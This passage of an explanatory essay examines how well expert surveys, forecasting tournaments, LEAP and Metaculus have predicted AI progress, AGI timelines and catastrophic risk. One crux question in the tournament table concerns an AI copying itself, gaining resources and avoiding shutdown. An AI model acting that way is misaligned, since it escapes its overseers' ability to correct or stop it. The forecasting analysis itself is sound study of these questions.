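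The two sides do not seem to have disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other's own list. Some of their other forecasts were also closer than their headline ones. Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

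The project's main task was to find "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important, because an answer that everyone expects changes nothing. For any event C and any catastrophe U, a consistent forecaster's probabilities obey

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the event a 35% chance. If the event would raise her forecast of the catastrophe to 28%, she must lower that forecast to about 15.7% if the event doesn't happen.

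An ideal crux would be an event that both sides agree would be decisive. If they differed only over whether it would happen, the answer would bring them together. The participants suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into questions. None came close to that ideal. The table gives each side's median for some of them, with the concerned group first. (The medians come from different people, so they don't fit the formula exactly.)

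| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | Catastrophe by 2100 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
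| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.10% |
| Government requires testing before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |

The question about METR was among the best, but on average it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups disagreed more sharply on a question with a later deadline, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. But if such growth did occur, the concerned group would still put the chance of the catastrophe at 26% and the sceptics at 0.5%, so even if they settled their argument about growth, most of their disagreement about the catastrophe would remain.

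The mathematics question is an early test of whether such events change either group's views on the risk. Neither group thought a yes was likely, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Unless the question's criteria turn out to be unusually strict, both groups gave it too low a probability. By their own forecasts, though, this should hardly change their views on the risk.

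Arithmetic explains some of this immobility. A sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. This limit does not explain the concerned group's immobility. Someone at 20% could consistently expect an even chance of falling to zero or rising to 40% by 2030, but the project found no question that would move the typical concerned participant that far.

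One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether people they trusted would change their minds. Participants may see such a change as a sign of important new evidence that they could not describe in advance, or they may simply follow their colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely.

The two sides started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out many large mammals. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system first.

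### What resolves in 2030

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, as does the tournament's next set of questions. On several cruxes, such as whether governments will require testing, the sides are far enough apart that the answer would clearly favour one of them. The 2030 questions about AI cover its abilities and its economic effects, including the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Other questions concern global temperature, solar and wind power, the use of nuclear weapons, and deadly epidemics.

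The best-known question is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Only five AI experts answered the question, and its resolution depends on one philosopher's judgment, but if he does affirm it, people will probably still cite it as a victory for the experts.

The 2030 answers will extend the test of the participants' accuracy from about three years to eight. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who do well over eight years hold different views on the long-run risks. It leaves open how much a good record on AI in 2030 should count in favour of someone's forecast for 2100.

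## Surveys and panels of AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took dozens of hours of each participant's time and included only about thirty AI experts. A survey can reach thousands because it takes only minutes. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 questioned researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

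For each milestone, half the respondents name the years by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimate the chance that it will arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgment. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three points. The curve also eventually rises to 100%, even for someone who thinks the milestone may never come. The way the forecasts are combined can also change the result. If five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2043 at 5%, 10%, 20%,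 90% and 95%, their mean is 44% and their median is 20%, and a newspaper could report either as what researchers think.

### Who answers

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers, and 15% of those it reached responded to its survey, which took about 15 minutes. It offered each of them $50, or the same amount for charity, whatever they answered. The answers were also anonymous, so neither their payment nor their reputations depended on being accurate.

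A low response rate biases a survey's results only if nonrespondents hold different views from respondents. If 60% of respondents hold some view but only 40% of nonrespondents do, the true share at a 15% response rate is 43%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the real difference is probably small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about human extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts did find one bias in the forecast dates for human-level AI. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the rest, so full participation would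 probably have produced an earlier date.

These are good replies to the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. However, everyone on the mailing list works on AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do. So far, most of the respondents' mistakes have been to underestimate what it can do.

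### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when people could build machines that do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone will adopt it. Respondents have consistently predicted full automation more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence. Full automation should come no later, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

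| Survey | Every task: 10% chance by | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 10% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the tasks and occupations questions got such different answers. Only the tasks question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question comes after several questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about these may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. These factors could explain a gap of a few years, but it is hard to see how they could explain one of seventy years if respondents had a settled view.

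Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040, while those who named a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which is more accurate. A journalist could take 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey and describe each as the researchers' forecast for human-level AI.

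The survey's figures for extinction are also inconsistent. One group of respondents gave a median of 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group, asked only about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The averages were closer, at 16% and 19%, but with samples this large even that gap is unlikely to be chance. The 5% figure is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't reliably measure how likely they think it is.

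Changes between surveys are also hard to interpret. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for "every task" moved 13 years closer, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average. Researchers may have changed their minds mainly about difficult tasks that were not on the list. In the year after ChatGPT came out, they may also have felt that AI in general was closer without working out what that meant for any particular task.

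### Early grading of the 2016 survey

In 2023, Alexander checked the 32 specific milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* and at first found the 2016 respondents astonishingly accurate. They had been too early on six and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it first did so that year. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

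Respondents to the 2022 survey, a similar group answering the same questions, did much worse. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had been reached earlier than the new medians and none later. Some had been reached before the survey began. The AI Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that in 2027. They may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something already done. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

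Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. Someone who always says "seven years" would have predicted 2023 in 2016, which turned out to be right, and 2029 in 2022. Between those two surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone became three years later, about half the six-year shift this habit would produce. If Alexander is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck.

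Later events also make the 2016 forecasts look worse. Respondents had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2023 it was too early to call that wrong. By November 2026, Brune and van Erven (2026) wrote in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that AI was helping to produce research-level proofs at a pace and cost that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. Scoring forecasts early leaves out most of the milestones that forecasters expected far in the future, so it can miss their largest errors.

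Respondents in 2022 were also overconfident. Eight of the nine early milestones arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance. If the stated chances were right, only about three of the 32 milestones on the list should ever arrive that early. ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate surprises would be. But Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, found the same overconfidence in his own exercise, where people's 90% ranges for the future of AI were far too narrow.

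### The Millennium Prize forecast

The 2023 survey asked when AI would be able to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans", giving as examples problems such as the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Todd reports that the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. The forecast date had apparently moved slightly later despite a year of rapid progress, though the two figures may combine the answers in different ways.

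The event came within two years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

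The Riemann proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes result comes closer, since the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the problem. The survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Under that definition, it would be hard to argue that the milestone is still decades away.

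A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, but the researchers probably thought such an early solution was unlikely. If the chance were the same every year, a median about 30 years away would imply a 4–5% chance in the first two. Most people expected AI to keep improving, so they probably gave the early years less than that. Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance do sometimes happen. But the same population had also put the 2022 milestones much too late, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

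Small changes in wording made a large difference here too. A panel that began in 2025 estimated the chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The median expert put it at 60%, the most confident quarter at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less. Both 2026 proofs clearly meet that standard, 14 years before the deadline. But a question that required the Clay institute to pay the prize would still be open, because nobody has claimed the money.

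### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament started in June 2025 and plan to run through 2028. It has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each month, participants make forecasts on a new theme, usually giving a range as well as a central figure, and explain their reasons in writing. The organisers know who made each forecast, so they can eventually find out which people were accurate. AI Impacts cannot do this because the answers it collects are anonymous.

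Some questions will be settled by a number that someone else publishes, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and others by the panel's own later answers. For example, the organisers asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The experts' average answer was 23%. This is a predicted share of votes, but the organisers at first reported it as a probability.

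The panel's question about AGI similarly asks whether, before 2100, most panelists will agree that a commercial AI system beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance in a survey from April and May 2026. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

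The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance, the probability is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 50% by about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of it happening this century, with a slightly earlier date of 2047, although in the 2022 tournament they had expected advanced AI much later than the experts did.

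In the same survey, the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the averages changed little over the nine months, although AI advanced faster than most of them had expected. The experts' average went from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went higher and 11% went lower.

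### What has resolved so far

Most of the panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 are still open, but AI has already surpassed several of them. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts, and his own, with events up to October 2026.

| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's own forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 23% of experts expected AI to master it by the end of 2030 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
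| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 33% or more around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for all leading AI companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

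The programming result looks worst for the experts, because AI reached their figure for 2030 within weeks of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But according to a reader's comment on that post, the test had only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five, compared with about two for the experts' 2026 forecast of 14%. (Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the site changes its problems regularly.) A difference of three problems is weak evidence by itself, but the experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and by much more.

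The METR forecasts are inconsistent about the pace of progress. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Eight hours is only about 1.2 doublings from 3.4, so they apparently expected each doubling after December to take between two and a half and three years. Superforecasters gave 2028, which requires a milder slowdown.

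Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many extended the trend for the short question and chose a date that sounded reasonable for the longer one, as Alexander suspects the survey respondents did. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027.

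Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. That is quite a loose standard. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. Allowing for a threefold delay, his forecast would still count as only slightly too optimistic if it came true by the end of 2027.

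### Forecasters who expected more

Not all forecasts are low. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress that year, and 421 did. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were an unusual group. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI helped compare the respondents' median forecasts with the actual results.

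| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
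| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting scores to rise 16 points when they rose nine. Several had argued that companies trained their models specifically for this test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found both arguments sound and could not fully explain the shortfall. Faulty questions probably don't account for it, since at least one model had solved 87% of the problems when the results of all models were combined.

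Overall, though, this group forecast the test results well. Their belief that human-level AI was near was probably not the reason, because respondents who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The forecasts also covered only a year, and someone who simply extended existing trends would have come close on most of these measures. On Cybench, where the group's forecast was 20 points too low, few of those who explained their forecasts had looked at the trend.

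They did worse outside the tests. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting point. Tripling the correct starting point, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise the rating to high.

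People inside AI companies expect still more. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. LEAP's industry experts, by contrast, gave much the same forecasts as its economists and computer scientists. Only 20 of these 76 people worked at leading AI companies, so a panel of "industry experts" can easily miss the views of those building the most advanced systems. Those builders see new models first, but their shares and careers also depend on AI's success.

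### Jobs and growth

As Todd notes, most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now. LEAP's median expert also expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, slower than its past trend of 6.8%.

Forecasters who predicted little effect on jobs may have been right for the wrong reasons. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and other workers. If most forecasters reason this way, those who predicted little effect because they expected slow technical progress underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026 and overestimated how quickly such abilities would affect employment. These mistakes cancelled out, so correcting only the first would have made their job forecasts worse.

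## Metaculus and its questions about artificial general intelligence

Metaculus is the forecasting platform people cite most often for AGI dates. Its users can revise their forecasts at any time, unlike survey respondents, and the site scores their accuracy. But its track record on AI comes mostly from short-range questions, and its two best-known AGI questions are narrower than most readers would suppose.

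### The record on AI questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. The questions carried prize money and had horizons of six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

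Prieto doubted that the evidence was good enough to conclude that AI improves quickly on tests but matters less outside them. Some of the computing questions concerned ranked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in research. Todd found that by 2026 forecasters were underestimating AI companies' revenue as well as AI test scores.

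About 70% of the final forecasts beat a baseline that treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. On a logarithmic scale where the baseline scores zero and higher is better, the average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The questions may have been harder than usual, or forecasters may have been less careful despite the prizes. Some of the errors were also very large. When the true value fell below the forecasters' median, meaning they had expected too much progress, it was below their 10th percentile more than half the time. If they were calibrated, that would happen about one time in five.

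Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, but his test was too weak for this to be good evidence that distance doesn't matter. His 95% interval for the effect of each extra unit of waiting time on the score ran from −0.002 to 0.002. If he measured the wait in days, as seems likely from the size of the number, an extra year could have changed the score by up to 0.73 in either direction, which is more than the average score.

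Metaculus published its own analysis in 2023, after a critic pointed out that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI had a Brier score of 0.237, not much better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked for the company, replied that this figure came from a small subset. They scored all 152 resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes-or-no and 88 numerical. For the numerical ones, they used a measure that averages the Brier scores of all forecasts of the form "the answer will be below x". Lower scores are better on both measures.

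| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Users' median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing answer | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast counts users with good records more heavily and then pushes the result towards the extremes. This helped on the yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on the numerical ones. One of the analysts explained in a comment on Metaculus's post that the users were already overconfident on the numerical AI questions they got most wrong, so pushing their forecasts further made them worse.

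These scores show that the users knew something. Mühlbacher and Scoblic also calculated that perfectly calibrated forecasters would have scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with good calibration. But the know-nothing answer is easy to beat. By July 2021, 41 questions on whether an AI development would happen by a given date had resolved, and only 11 of the developments had happened. Someone who answered 27% every time would have scored 0.196, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Metaculus also averages each score over the whole time a question is open, including the last weeks, when the answer may be almost obvious.

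### Why the resolved questions mislead

Questions that ask for a date resolve when the event happens, so the first to resolve are those whose events happened early. Suppose a hundred unrelated milestones each have a median date ten years away and the same chance of arriving every year. After three years, about 19 will have arrived, all of them before their medians. Anyone who graded only those 19 would conclude that the forecasters had predicted dates much too late, even if the full set of forecasts was perfectly calibrated.

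By July 2021, seven of the 41 Metaculus questions that asked for the date of an AI event had resolved, six of them earlier than users expected. But the full set suggested that events were happening later than expected. Users had given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of having happened by then, and only two had. A fair check has to include the questions that are still open and compare how many events the forecasts implied would have happened with how many did.

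Questions with a fixed deadline don't have this problem, because they resolve on schedule whatever happens, but the short-range ones resolve first. Most of the questions Prieto could grade came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and his comparison of horizons stopped at about two years.

The mix of subjects is another reason not to apply this record to ten-year forecasts of AGI. Metaculus's 152 questions covered company funding, export bans, laws and the popularity of research fields as well as what AI could do. Mühlbacher and Scoblic acknowledge that doing well on such a mix "doesn't guarantee that predictions on any specific AI question will be accurate". They argue that users who misjudge the drivers of progress, such as access to hardware, will probably misjudge AGI too. A good record on such questions is therefore only weak evidence that AGI forecasts will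 be accurate, though a poor one would be a reason to doubt them.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, which people often call weak and strong. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the weak one. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation;
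- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

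Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the strong question, which has harder conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine;
- control suitable robot hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, the collection of exam questions from many subjects;
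- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a test called APPS, with one attempt at each.

The strong question has changed since people began forecasting on it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copied the question, requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a minimum average. The text that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* captured in March 2026 requires only the minimum average on MMLU. Forecasts from before and after the change therefore answer slightly different questions.

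The exam-style conditions no longer look difficult. AI has achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than SAT mathematics, and leading models score above 90% on MMLU. But the SAT condition also requires that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT papers. That would be hard to show for a leading model, because companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text and don't publish full lists of it.

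*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the most difficult of the weak question's four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a commercial chatbot will reveal that it is a machine by politely explaining why it can't help. To pass, a company would have to build a system to impersonate a person, and it may have no reason to. Few companies now have much to gain, either, from a system that can play Montezuma's Revenge, the 1984 video game used in another of the conditions. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, one trader bet on "no" because of that game and the requirement that a single system meet all the conditions.

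The robot requirement is probably the main obstacle on the strong question. Either way, the outcome can depend on whether anyone runs the test. The strong question can also be resolved by a credible statement from a system's developers that it meets the conditions, or by a majority vote of a committee of three, consisting of the question's author and two AI experts he picks.

A system could meet every condition on either list without being general in any ordinary sense. The tasks are short, so passing is little evidence that a machine could run a project for a month. A company could also train one network on exactly these tasks. The rule that the system must be "unified" excludes a bundle of separate programs, but it requires only things like being able to explain an exam answer. A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its author would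 not feel comfortable calling the qualifying system AGI. Only seven people had traded on it, so the figure is weak evidence, but the author worried that a rigid model unable to acquire new skills could still qualify.

Conversely, an AI that could do all office work and most scientific research would change the economy, but the strong question would stay open if the AI couldn't put together a toy car. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, but that did not help meet any of the eight conditions.

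Some users may ignore these conditions and, seeing a question about "the first general AI system", enter the date when they expect AGI as they understand it. Metaculus users' answer to a related question makes this more plausible. In the second half of 2026, they expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, around January 2030. Their median for the strong question was November 2030. Taken at face value, these forecasts put superintelligence ten months before a system that can assemble the Ferrari, though different people answered the questions and medians don't add exactly.

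### How the dates have moved

In 2020, Metaculus users forecast that AGI was about 50 years away, according to Longterm Wiki. By early 2025, the median forecast on the strong question was five years away. The table shows the medians since then. For the strong question, it also shows the middle half of the users' combined probability in brackets, where a figure exists.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
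|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 4, 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| Early September 2025 | April 16, 2027 | |
| End of September 2025 | November 21, 2027 | |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
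| After November 10, 2026 | | April 15, 2030 |

Neither question had resolved by its latest date in the table. The strong question's median date had moved three and a half years later and then all the way back. In Metaculus's figures, that date was just over five years away in February 2025, eight years away in October, and less than three and a half years away most recently.

Smaller movements are mostly noise. In early September 2025, Metaculus's median for the weak question was April 2027. By the end of the month it had moved seven months later, and about two weeks after that it had moved three months earlier. New forecasters can also move a median without anyone changing their mind, and the number of people forecasting on the strong question rose from about 1,500 to 1,900 between February 2025 and November 2026.

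A median can keep moving later even when the forecasts are good. If AGI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, the median is always nearly ten years away, and every year without AGI moves it back a year. When somebody opened the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, the median for Metaculus's question about weak AGI was October 18, 2025. That day passed without a resolution, but a median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening.

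The forecast's shift of about four decades between 2020 and 2025 is harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove incompetence either. Suppose a user in 2020 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. By the same arithmetic that limited the sceptics about AI risk, she could consistently expect at most a 20% chance of ever raising that to 50%. So either the users were surprised in a way that good forecasters occasionally should be, or they gave too little weight to evidence available in 2020. One question isn't enough to tell which. The low forecasts for AI test scores in other tournaments and panels make the second explanation more likely, but they don't show that the newer date is right.

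Forecasts can also be tested for moving back and forth too much. If a forecaster is consistent, the squared changes in her probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is her starting probability. From 50%, the expected total is 0.25. Interpolating between the quartiles in the table puts Metaculus users' probability of AGI by April 2030 at about 50% in February 2025, 33% in late October and 50% again in November 2026. Those two changes of 17 points add up to about 0.06, nearly a quarter of the expected total, even though the probability ended where it began. Good and bad news can alternate, so one such episode is only weak evidence of excessive movement, but a planner who followed the median would have changed her plans twice and ended up with the original ones.

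The range would have been more useful to her. In February 2025, users gave an interval from October 2026 to April 2038 for the strong question, and every later median falls inside it. That interval is too wide for choosing a date, but it more accurately describes what the users knew.

### The case for imperfect criteria

Defenders of these questions can reply that a precise definition with known faults is better than none. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), gives an example of a forecast without one. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions each year and grades them the next. It judged two of its previous ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. In October 2026, the last of its predictions for the next twelve months was simply "AGI 2027". Lee asks what anyone could grade it against.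 If a company announces AGI in 2027 and its rivals disagree, Benaich and his critics can each say they were right.

Metaculus's lists of conditions at least let people see what they disagree about. Someone who thinks the robot condition is irrelevant can discount the date for that reason, which they couldn't do if "artificial general intelligence" were left undefined. The conditions also make it harder to change the standard afterwards, provided the wording stays the same. Each task is narrow, but a single system that did all of them without special training could probably do many other things.

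Precise resolution criteria can also cause problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He was writing about forecasting in general. A technicality matters less to a reader who knows about it, but the headline date is usually quoted without the list of conditions.

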